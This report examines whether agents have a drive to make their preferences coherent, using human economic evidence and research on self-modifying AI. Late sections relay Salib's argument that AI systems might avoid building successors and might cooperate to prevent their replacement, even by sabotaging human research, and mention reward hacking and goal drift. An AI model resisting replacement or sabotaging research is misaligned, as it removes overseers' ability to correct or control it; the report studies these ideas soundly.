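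Gottlieb and Zhang prove these results mathematically and do not test them on real customers. They also show that a firm with enough market power can keep the gains for itself and leave the customer worse off than if she had never signed. Even the favourable case makes it hard to infer a drive toward rationality from orderly behaviour, because the customer spends her income almost as an expected-utility maximizer would without seeing any inconsistency in herself or trying to remove one. The firm is only trying to win her business by offering a plan it knows she will not follow.

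## Reasons to leave an inconsistency in place

A person who notices her own inconsistency may leave it in place because fixing it would be more trouble than it is worth. Anyone can say this about any inconsistency that persists, so the explanation needs a way to distinguish repairs that are worth making from those that aren't, and evidence about how much harm inconsistencies do.

### When a repair pays

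The following condition is new to this report. A repair pays when

*L* × *T* > *C* + *q* × *H*

Here *L* is the loss a person can expect from the inconsistency each year, *T* is the number of years she has left to benefit, and *C* is the value of the resources the repair takes, including her time. *q* is the probability that she botches the repair, and *H* is the harm that would result. The condition does not discount future losses, and it assumes that the repair works completely unless she botches it. The left side should count for less if she discounts the future or doubts that the repair will work.

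Suppose a woman has $3,000 in a savings account that pays 2 percent and owes $3,000 on a credit card that charges 20 percent. Because she thinks of her savings as untouchable, she is in effect borrowing at 20 percent to lend at 2, which she would never do knowingly. But if she uses the savings to pay off the card, she may run up the debt again and have no savings left. Now suppose a man prefers Thai food to Italian, Italian to Mexican, and Mexican to Thai. He occasionally pays to change a booking and then changes it back. If he tries to make his preferences consistent, he may talk himself out of a cuisine he enjoys.

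| | Savings and card debt | Taste in restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per year | $540 | $4 |
| Years left | 5 | 30 |
| Total loss | $2,700 | $120 |
| Cost of the repair | $50 | $100 |
| Expected harm from botching it | 10% of $2,000 = $200 | 10% of $500 = $50 |
| Does it pay? | Yes, 2,700 is more than 250 | No, 120 is less than 150 |

The woman should move her money, and the man should go on changing his bookings. Which of them is more typical depends on how large *L* is for real people.

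### What incoherence costs

Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, calculated how much money a trader could have made from real shoppers' inconsistent choices. In an invented example, coffee costs $6 a jar and cereal $4 a box in March, and the prices are swapped in April. A shopper buys three jars and one box in March, then one jar and three boxes in April. She spends $22 each month, although the other month's basket would have cost her only $18. Each month she seems to prefer that month's basket to the other. A trader who could buy each basket at the other month's prices and sell it to her for $22 would make $4 on each, for a total of $8, or about 18 percent of the $44 she spends.

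Echenique and colleagues applied this calculation to two years of supermarket records for 494 households in a Midwestern American city. At some point, 396 of them made purchases that no fixed utility function could explain. But a trader exploiting a typical inconsistency would have earned only about 6 percent of the household's food spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly bill of $213.

Nobody took this money, and the trader is "a fictional character" who would have to know in March what the household was going to buy in April. The households may also have been consistent, because the records give shelf prices and some shoppers paid less by using coupons. Echenique and colleagues tested whether price errors of this size could explain the violations, and they couldn't rule it out for any of them. Their test is lenient, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, only about 5 percent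 of the violations were too large for the errors to explain.

*Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) defends the amount a trader could pump from a consumer as a useful measure of how far that consumer departs from maximizing utility. The amount therefore measures incoherence, not harm. It is also hard to calculate. Two years of purchases, grouped into 26 periods, allow about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues checked only cycles of two to four periods. In a comment on their work, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that computing a household's average loss across its violations becomes impractical with large datasets. Checking whether any violation exists is quick, so a shopper could easily learn that she was inconsistent, but not what all her inconsistencies might cost her. The effort of finding that out is part of *C*.

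The sum at stake looks much larger in *Who Is (More) Rational?* by Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014). They gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 problems each. In each problem, a person divided points between two accounts, and the computer then chose one account at random to pay out. The exchange rate between the accounts varied from problem to problem, so a person's choices could contradict each other. On average, a person's budgets would have had to shrink by about 12 percent to remove all the contradictions.

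They then compared each household's wealth with the consistency of the member who managed its finances. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family circumstances, an increase of one standard deviation in consistency went with 15 to 19 percent more wealth. For a household with the average wealth in their data, about €164,000, that is roughly €25,000 to €31,000.

Nearly everyone should work on consistency if it caused this difference, but Choi and colleagues interpret consistency in the experiment as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions. People with that ability would choose better mortgages and savings plans whether or not they ever removed a contradiction from their preferences. For example, more consistent people were more likely to own their homes, which Dutch tax law strongly favours. Consistency was only weakly correlated (0.19) with scores on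 a three-question test of cognitive reflection, and controlling for those scores only somewhat reduced its association with wealth. But the study had no full intelligence test, so it could not rule out that intelligence explains much of the rest.

Consistency alone cannot make people rich, because a foolish rule can be perfectly consistent. Someone who puts every point in the same account, even when points there are expensive, gets a perfect score for consistency but wastes money. In the experiment, 29 people did almost exactly that.

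### The search for people who had paid

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for direct evidence that incoherence is harmful. They searched for research on money pumps and found 107 articles, none of which showed a person repeatedly losing money because of circular preferences.

They also searched for evidence that preference reversals leave people worse off. Suppose a person prefers lottery A, which offers a good chance of a small prize, to lottery B, which offers a small chance of a large one, but names a lowest selling price of $3 for A and $5 for B. A trader can sell her B for $5, swap it for A, and buy A back for $3, which leaves her $2 poorer. Of 1,036 articles, only four tested whether people who reversed their preferences were worse off as a result.

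In those four experiments, researchers traded against the participants in this way, and in three of them the participants learned quickly. In one, the reversal rate began at 33 percent, halved after three rounds and fell below 5 percent after the ninth. In another, reversals disappeared within three rounds for all but 2 of 54 people. In the experiment where participants did not learn quickly, reversals stayed about as common as before, although the average cost of each one fell by 39 percent.

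Arkes and colleagues asked about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, sicker or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. They acknowledge that the lack of evidence for harm doesn't show there is none, since many researchers may have considered the harm too obvious to test. Gigerenzer (2019) repeats the conclusion that incoherence does little measurable harm in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, but he was one of the three researchers who first reached it.

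Coherence may also have little to do with being right. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, most of them economists, about a blood test for prostate cancer. The consistency of their probability estimates was uncorrelated with accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. *Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that past a certain point, changes that make a person's judgments more accurate often make them less coherent. For example, a forecaster who uses the best available method for each subject may get answers that are inconsistent with each other.

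Arkes and colleagues searched for work on circular preferences, preference reversals, framing and irrelevant alternatives. Conflicts over smoking, exercise and debt are different because they harm people even if nobody tries to exploit them, as when a smoker damages his lungs. The review therefore supports leaving abstract inconsistencies alone, but it does not show that time inconsistency is harmless.

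### Losses that need an exploiter

The shoppers could have lost $12.80 to a trader who knew everything about them, but no such trader existed. Competition may be one reason why real traders do not exploit such shoppers. Laibson and Yariv prove in *Safety in Markets* that competitive markets protect consumers whom a monopolist could have exploited. Omohundro's traveller, for example, pays to go round a circle of cities. If one driver charges her a dollar above his costs for each leg, others will undercut him until hardly any profit remains.

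Someone who trades in a circle still pays the cost of each trade. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) conclude that when trading is costly, people are likely to fall into money-losing sequences only if they misjudge their own future behaviour. Someone who foresees the whole sequence can refuse to start it. This fits the Mexican pawnshop customers, who lost money on loans they wrongly expected to repay.

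The proof also weakens Omohundro's argument that markets make people more rational. If competition removes the profit from exploiting people's mistakes, people are under much less pressure to change.

These findings fit the limited-worth explanation. People try hardest to change when an inconsistency damages their health or savings, and they mostly leave other inconsistencies alone. They also corrected their preference reversals once a trader made the reversals cost them money. But the no-drive explanation predicts much the same behavior, because these changes also served other goals, such as keeping one's money.

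### Why an agent might decline to become rational

Armstrong and colleagues, who used humans as a counterexample to Omohundro, also argue that an agent could understand the case for becoming an expected-utility maximizer and still reasonably refuse.

An incoherent agent is exploitable in theory, but people are fairly good at avoiding exploitation in practice. Shoppers buy extended warranties and fall for marketing gimmicks, but few lose money repeatedly to the same obvious trick. An agent that could keep its losses this small would have little reason to change. A perfect maximizer would find even small avoidable losses intolerable, but an agent that is not yet a maximizer may tolerate them. The benefits of changing are also limited, because no real agent can calculate the expected utility of every action.

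Their second argument is that an agent might lose something it values. An expected-utility maximizer sacrifices anything outside its utility function for the smallest gain within it. Suppose a woman decides to judge all her choices by a formula that includes her income and health but not friendship. Dinners with friends cost money and leave her less time to sleep, so by the formula she should always stay home. A miser whose rule against spending has become a compulsion has made a similar mistake. An agent that does not fully understand its own values could easily leave some of them out of its utility function.

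Such a loss may be permanent. A person who adopts a bad formula will probably miss her friends and abandon it. An agent that had rewritten its preferences would no longer value friendship, so it would see nothing to correct, and its later improvements would make it better at pursuing the wrong goal. This makes *H* very large in the repair condition. The argument is therefore stronger for a machine that can rewrite itself than for people. People can usually undo their attempts at self-improvement easily, so the argument explains little about why they remain inconsistent.

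Armstrong and colleagues add that the pressure to become rational is strongest among competitors who will exploit any weakness they find. In a friendlier group, members might all agree to give up some individual rationality to keep the group together.

### Replies to the case for staying as one is

Omohundro replies to the point about exploitation that a system examining its own design will consider every possible vulnerability, including those nobody is exploiting yet. A person who has never met a swindler may still want to know how one could cheat her.

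However, a possible exploiter matters only in proportion to how likely he is to appear. If a flaw would cost $10,000 if discovered, and the chance of discovery is one in a thousand each year, it costs $10 a year on average. That is $300 over thirty years, which justifies a $50 repair but not a $500 one.

An agent can also wait until someone exploits the flaw and repair it then. Most participants in the preference reversal experiments did this after a few rounds of trading. Waiting is sensible when the first loss is small and easy to notice, but not when it could be ruinous or when the exploiter can hide what he is doing. Omohundro's reply is therefore convincing for serious flaws, but does not show that a system would remove all the minor ones.

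The fear of losing values is less of a problem for Omohundro, because an agent that refuses a rewrite for this reason is protecting its goals, as he predicts. He also expects the agent to study itself closely before changing anything, which should make a mistake less likely. It also doesn't have to rewrite everything at once. The woman with the card debt can pay it off without deciding how many dollars a friendship is worth. An agent that proceeded this way would lose few of its values by accident, but it might stop once it had removed the flaws that hurt it and never adopt a single utility function.

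Omohundro can accept that as well. His claim already makes an exception for repairs whose drawbacks outweigh their benefits, so it predicts that a system will stop making repairs at that point. Much of Armstrong and colleagues' disagreement with him is then about how soon that point arrives. They come close to this conclusion themselves when they say the strong version of the thesis assumes that the advantages of being harder to exploit outweigh the risks of becoming a maximizer.

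### Whether evidence could refute the claim

That exception may make Omohundro's claim too hard to refute, as would redescribing every failure to self-improve as a worthwhile trade. A defender can cite effort, the risk of a mistake, the loss of flexibility and any value the inconsistency was protecting as reasons to leave it in place, and can add to the list after seeing what people did. Both this objection and the repair condition are original to this report.

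A defender can also explain away the inconsistency. Arkes and colleagues borrow an example from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. His choice between an apple and nothing depends on a second apple that he would not have eaten, which breaks the rule about irrelevant alternatives. Arkes and colleagues conclude that being incoherent can be polite. But if taking the last apple counts as a different outcome from taking one of two, the guest's preferences are coherent. That description is reasonable here, but someone determined enough could find a similar one for almost any choice.

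The remedy is to estimate the loss from an inconsistency, and the difficulty and risk of repairing it, before looking at what people do. The claim then makes predictions that could fail. Repairs should become more common as the loss grows and as the repair gets easier, and people should make most of the repairs that are clearly worthwhile. It would count against the claim if most people declined easy and safe repairs to inconsistencies that they knew were hurting them, and even more so if larger losses made no difference.

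The preference reversal experiments were a fair test of this kind. The participants could have gone on losing money, but they mostly stopped after they had lost some, as anyone who dislikes losing money might. Omohundro's more distinctive prediction is that a system will repair itself before it is exploited. The participants in Ohio who changed their choices to fit a rule did so before anyone had exploited them. The conflicts they left in place are only weak evidence against his prediction, because so little money was at stake.

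The pawnshop customers come closest to refuting the claim. Most of those offered a cheap way to avoid a serious loss declined it, and the drawbacks that DiTraglia and colleagues examined did not explain why. The claim survives because the borrowers did not think they had a problem. A better test would tell borrowers how often people like them default, check that they believed the figure applied to them, and offer the choice again. If most of those who believed it still refused, a defender of the claim would need to find another drawback and show that it existed before they refused.

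Human evidence could therefore refute the claim that goal-seekers have a motive to remove harmful inconsistencies. The claim does not predict how coherent they will become until someone estimates the drawbacks of the repairs, so there is no such prediction for the evidence to refute. Omohundro does not estimate these drawbacks. In the 2008 talk, he mentions them and then proceeds "on the assumption that all AIs want to be rational". A system might want to be rational and still stop far short of it if the remaining repairs took too many resources or carried too much risk.

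## Whether greater power of self-modification would make the difference

People need a lot of resources to repair their preferences, because they change them mainly through practice, personal rules and a few drugs. A defender of Omohundro's claim can use this weak-means explanation to accept the whole human record and still expect AI systems to become coherent, because a program can be much easier to edit than a brain.

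The quality of the forecast depends on what self-modification involves. It can include reading one's own workings, changing them, testing a change on a copy, undoing it, and spreading it to many copies. An agent may have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a dieter on an appetite drug changes how her brain responds to food but can't read its workings.

### Five powers compared

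People know themselves poorly, like the gym members who overestimated how often they would exercise. A large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is easier to inspect in one respect. It consists of billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts, and anyone who has the file can look up each number exactly. But looking up the numbers does not show what the model will pursue. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that the goals a model picks up in training are scattered across billions of weights, where nobody knows how to find them. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, January 2026) still described extracting hidden goals as important work to be done. An AI agent also includes ordinary program code, called a scaffold, which tells the model which tools it has and what to do next. The agent can read this code as easily as any other program.

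*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets a model produce its own training material. The model rewrites new information as training examples and can also choose settings for the training, which makes lasting changes to its weights. The researchers reward the model for examples that improve its later performance. The model influences its weights through the examples and settings it chooses, but the training software makes the changes.

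Agents can edit their scaffolds more directly. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) presents coding agents that edit their own code to improve it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several successors, including Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own scaffold, mainly its tools, while working on a task.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also shows how much testing matters. It is named after the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. That machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite increased its expected utility, which is close to what Omohundro had in mind. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) recounts that for years there was no workable version. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses trials instead of proof. It keeps an archive of agents, lets some of them produce altered versions of themselves, and uses the test results to decide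 which versions to keep. People cannot test changes to themselves this way, because they have no duplicate on which to try a new temperament first.

A program can easily undo a change if someone has kept the old version. A person can stop taking a drug, but she cannot restore her brain to an earlier state. However, someone has to want the program's old version back. In a reply to readers on the Alignment Forum, Salib argued that a successor with changed goals would not want to revert, because it would protect its new goals. A backup is therefore much safer if a person or an unchanged copy controls it. Ulysses similarly left the ropes to a crew who could not hear the Sirens.

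Humans are furthest behind software in how easily they can spread an improvement. A company can spread one by copying a file. A woman who has trained herself out of procrastinating can tell her friends how she did it, but each of them still has to go through the training.

| Power | Humans | AI systems in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Introspection, often mistaken | Code is readable; weights are visible but hard to interpret |
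| Writing | Practice, personal rules, drugs | Some models write their own training material, and some agents edit their own code |
| Testing | On oneself | On copies, before anyone adopts the change |
| Undoing | Slow and partial | Exact, if someone kept the old version and chooses to restore it |
| Spreading | Each person has to learn separately | Copy the file |

AI systems have the advantage in every row, but it is smallest in the first, and a drive toward rationality depends heavily on that power. An agent that cannot read its own preferences has to discover its inconsistencies from its behaviour, as people do. The other powers then let it fix whatever it has measured, but the people who run these systems largely control those powers. For instance, the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot alter the procedure that selects which of them to keep.

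### One repair for a million copies

The previous section's condition for a worthwhile repair concerned a single agent. With *N* copies that share the same flaw, it becomes

*N* × *L* × *T* > *C* + *N* × *q* × *H*

The letters mean what they did before, except that the yearly loss *L* and the harm from a botched repair *H* are now per copy. The cost of the repair, *C*, counts only once for all the copies, because someone can design the repair for one and copy it to the rest at almost no expense.

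Suppose an inconsistency costs each copy of a model $3 a year, and developers will replace the model after one year. Repairing the inconsistency costs $400,000 in research and $100,000 in testing. Even after testing, the repair has a 1 percent chance of doing $100 of damage to every copy, an expected harm of $1 per copy.

| Copies | Total loss avoided | Repair and testing | Expected harm | Does it pay? |
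|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 | $500,000 | $1 | No |
| 100,000 | $300,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 | No |
| 1,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes |

The repair becomes worthwhile at 250,000 copies, so it would make sense for a million agents with this flaw but not for a single one. Flaws as trivial as the man's circular preferences among restaurants could therefore be worth removing from a widely used AI system.

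However, having more copies doesn't reduce the risk to each one, because a botched change reaches all of them. A large number of copies therefore helps only if the developers test the repair first. If they skip the testing and the chance of damage is 5 percent, the expected harm is $5 per copy. That is more than the $3 the repair would save, so the repair isn't worth making for any number of copies.

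Humans also share research costs. A drug company develops a GLP-1 drug once and sells it to millions, but each patient still has to pay for the doses and put up with the nausea. Copies of a language model have no such individual burden.

An agent that cares about what all the copies achieve counts the full $3 million, but one that cares only about its own results counts $3. Salib expects the second kind to be more common, because training usually rewards a model for what it does itself. A company that runs a million copies bears the losses of all of them. AI developers therefore have a strong motive to remove small inconsistencies, while the AI system itself may have none. Copies that each rewrote themselves could even end up with different preferences, because a rewrite locks in whatever preferences an agent has at the time.

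### Able to repair, when asked

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed how easy some repairs have become. They chose ten alignment failures, or ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and exploiting a flaw in a scoring rule. They then had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce each failure in a small language model.

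Five agents worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. For each of three to five tests, the evaluator calculated how much the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It combined these results using the geometric mean, so a method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none of it on the third scored zero. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Another program inspected the code for cheating, such as training on the test questions.

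The agents made steady progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test they had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents worked toward only one test, the improvement did not generalize. An agent that tested changes to itself would face the same risk of improving its score without fixing the flaw.

For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on proposals for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the researchers 20 percent. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The costs are easier to compare, at about $4 an hour for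 an agent and $150 for a researcher.

Some of these failures are fairly ordinary inconsistencies. A model that gives in to its users, for example, answers the same question differently depending on what each user believes. By training this out, the agents made another system more consistent, and did so faster than most people change a habit. But people chose the failures, wrote the tests and started the agents. The agents also worked on other models, and the experiment gave them no opportunity to ask whether they had the same faults. Their success shows that they can correct such faults in another model, but it is little evidence about whether they want to correct their own.

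The same limit applies to Anthropic's measurements of its own research. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. Anthropic used a 0-to-5 scale from the research organization Epoch AI, on which "leads" is level 4, meaning that the AI system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.

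Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that at level 5 the system would also identify the problem, decide what to do about it, and test and deploy the solution without human involvement. Anthropic found no area of its research at that level. Identifying the problem matters most for the question of a drive, because a system with a drive would have to begin there. The 26 percent figure is also rough. Anthropic derived it from internal records such as Slack messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to assess AI-generated work carries risks.

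Self-training models and self-editing agents also pursue standards that researchers gave them. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that some newer systems can edit their own procedure for making improvements. This lets an agent change more, but it does not show that the agent would have started improving itself without instructions.

A direct test would be to give a model an unrelated task, a record of its own contradictory choices, and a tool for changing the preferences behind them, without mentioning consistency, and see whether it repaired the contradiction. Researchers would also need to offer a tool that made the model less consistent, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did with their opposite rules, in case it simply used whatever tool it had. They would need to vary how much harm the contradiction did, since the limited-worth explanation predicts more repairs when more is at stake. Even if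 the model did repair the contradiction, it might do so because it learned from human writing, which is full of praise for consistency.

### Why an AI system might decline to improve itself

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, denies that AI systems would use these powers freely. Salib first posted his paper in May 2023 and last revised it in October 2024. He argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to, and that the reasons are the ones people have for worrying about powerful AI. (He uses words such as "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, without assuming that it feels anything.)

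In his example, people reward an AI system for making paper clips. It earns the reward by bending metal, so it comes to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same reward. The successor finds casting more efficient and comes to value casting. It makes more paper clips, but the outcome is a disaster for the first system, because a stronger rival is now using up the metal it wants to bend.

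Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, and it happens in practice. Salib describes a program that learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When the researchers made keys plentiful, it kept collecting keys it didn't need. His other example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people came to want food and sex, and they kept wanting them after Darwin explained the origin of those desires.

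Other routes to improvement have similar problems. If a system's goal is to maximize the metal that it bends personally, each exact copy it makes of itself is a competitor. Salib regards faster hardware as a more limited and less risky improvement, although he thinks a very large increase in speed might still change a system's priorities.

Whether a system would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognizing the danger, improving itself, and giving a successor its own goals. Salib argues that they will probably arrive in that order, because each requires most of what the previous one requires, plus something more. A system would then be able to improve itself before it could do so safely, and would wait. He predicts that if AI systems have any influence over AI progress, it will level off for a time at roughly human ability.

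Omohundro expects a system to improve itself and also to protect its goals, and Salib replies that it often cannot do both. In terms of the repair condition, he claims that *q* and *H* are large. His argument is therefore strongest for repairs that settle a conflict between goals. An agent that values both bending and casting, with no fixed rate for trading one against the other, can become coherent only by deciding how much each one counts, and it may regret that decision by its present standards. Correcting an arithmetical error in its beliefs is much less risky.

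One reply is that a system could improve in many ways without changing its goals, by acquiring better tools or more accurate knowledge, making each change small, and checking the result before continuing. Salib's answer about unwanted reversals applies here. A system that has drifted slightly will check the next step by its new standards, so small steps can add up to a large change that no single check would catch. He allows that a system might predict the drift and stop in time, but thinks it would probably have to understand its own weights to do so. That understanding is the weakest of the five powers, so it limits the use of the others. Comparing each version with the original, rather than with the previous version, would help if the original remained in control.

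The argument also assumes that declining to improve itself is fairly safe for an AI system, which may be wrong. Salib notes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. A system that expects developers to replace it next year has less to lose by creating a successor that shares most of its goals, since the developers' replacement may share none of them. He suggests that AI systems might cooperate to prevent their replacement, even by sabotaging human research, but that requires much more than a reluctance to improve themselves.

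Events since 2024 fit part of his account. He observed that year that GPT-4 could explain the danger of more capable successors but was not yet very good at machine learning research. Claude now leads a quarter of that research at one company, while the problem of giving a successor the right goals remains unsolved, so the abilities have so far arrived in the order he expected. The reluctance to build successors is less apparent. But people assigned Claude this work after training it to do what they assign, so its cooperation is poor evidence either that it doesn't fear successors or that it has a drive to improve.

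### Does coherence rise with capability?

If capable systems tend to become coherent, stronger models might already be more coherent than weaker ones. Two groups of researchers have looked for this trend and reached apparently opposite conclusions.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested whether a single utility function could represent the choices that language models make across many scenarios. No utility function can represent circular preferences like those of Omohundro's traveller. The paper reports that more capable models appear to have more coherent values. It also tested whether the models value gambles by their expected utility.

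These are stated preferences, and people may not act on them. Many people would state quite orderly preferences about exercise on a Sunday and then not follow them on Monday. An interviewer who heard only what they said on Sunday would think their preferences coherent.

Hägele and colleagues looked at what models do when they make mistakes. They divided error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

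Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, and 1 for a model whose answers vary but are right on average.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10, and two models each try twice.

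| Model | Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 11 and 15 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Larger | 9 and 13 | 11 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |

The larger model is much more accurate, and its answers are no more scattered. But it counts as more incoherent because bias makes up a smaller share of its remaining error. A rise in measured incoherence therefore does not mean that a model has become more erratic.

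Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two reasoning models from OpenAI, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about AI safety. For most tasks, they collected at least 30 attempts per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Question difficulty cannot fully explain this, because the pattern also appeared among attempts at the same question. Variance made up a larger share of the error in the longer half of those attempts than in the shorter half, although accuracy was about the same.

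The effect of size was less clear. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models, but on the hardest questions its share stayed the same or rose, and the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster with size than variance did, so larger models improved more at finding the right target than at pursuing it consistently.

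The idea behind this research comes from a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of Hägele's co-authors, published on his blog in 2023. He asked one group of people to rank AI models, humans, other living things and organizations by intelligence, and a different group to rank them by how coherently they behaved. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

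The survey measured impressions, which can mislead. A clever person or a large company does many different things, so an observer will find it hard to name one goal that explains them all. But a utility function can include any number of goals. A woman who divides her week between surgery, chess and her children may look less single-minded than an ant and still make completely consistent choices.

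The two research programmes conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences are consistent with one another, and Hägele and colleagues tested whether a model makes the same mistakes repeatedly. A chess player who always wants to win but blunders unpredictably would do well on the first test and badly on the second. Omohundro's prediction covers both, since he expects a self-improving system to come close to the best behaviour its resources allow, and random blunders waste resources. On present evidence, stronger models may be getting closer to having a single scale of values, though they still fail to act on it consistently in long and difficult tasks. However, Hägele and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

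Neither result is much evidence about a drive, because training produced these models. If coherence rises with capability, the developers' methods may have caused it without any model having tried to repair itself. Hägele and colleagues also argue that very few of all possible systems of this kind optimize a fixed goal, so we should not expect AI systems to do so without considerable effort. This argument has the same weakness as Miller and Yampolskiy's argument about discount functions, because what is rare among all possible systems may be common among those that a particular process produces. The need for effort is also consistent with Omohundro's claim that the system itself would supply it.

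Hägele and colleagues found one simple fix. When they averaged several of a model's answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, and bias stayed the same. For the larger model in the table, whose error was 5, averaging four answers would reduce the error to 2, and averaging 16 would reduce it to 1.25. Going from 16 answers to 32 would double the computation but reduce the error by only another 0.125. An AI system with complete control over itself would still have to decide when to stop, as the limited-worth explanation predicts. In many real tasks, it could not average at all, because it could not undo an action and try again.

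### Where weak means stop explaining

The forecast is convincing about people who tried to change and failed. The smokers in the Philippines who forfeited their deposits had a motive to quit but lacked a strong enough tool. If they could edit a craving, test the edit on a copy and reverse it if it went wrong, the conflict between the craving and the wish to quit would probably not last long.

A lack of effective tools can also explain why some people never try to change themselves. Someone who expects to fail may not bother to try, but would with better tools. Others cannot try to fix an inconsistency because they have not noticed it, and they most need the ability to examine their own minds. The pawnshop borrowers who were sure they would recover their jewellery might have needed only an accurate view of their chances.

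But some people see an inconsistency, can easily remove it, and still leave it in place. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment could easily revise their choices, yet they left more than a third of their conflicts unresolved. Greater power would not have helped, because they were already able to fix them. They may have left the conflicts alone because only a few cents were at stake. An agent with the same flaw in a million copies might well fix it, but it would do so because more was at stake. Or they may not have minded being inconsistent, in which case an agent with the same motives would leave the conflicts alone even if it had perfect control over its own code.
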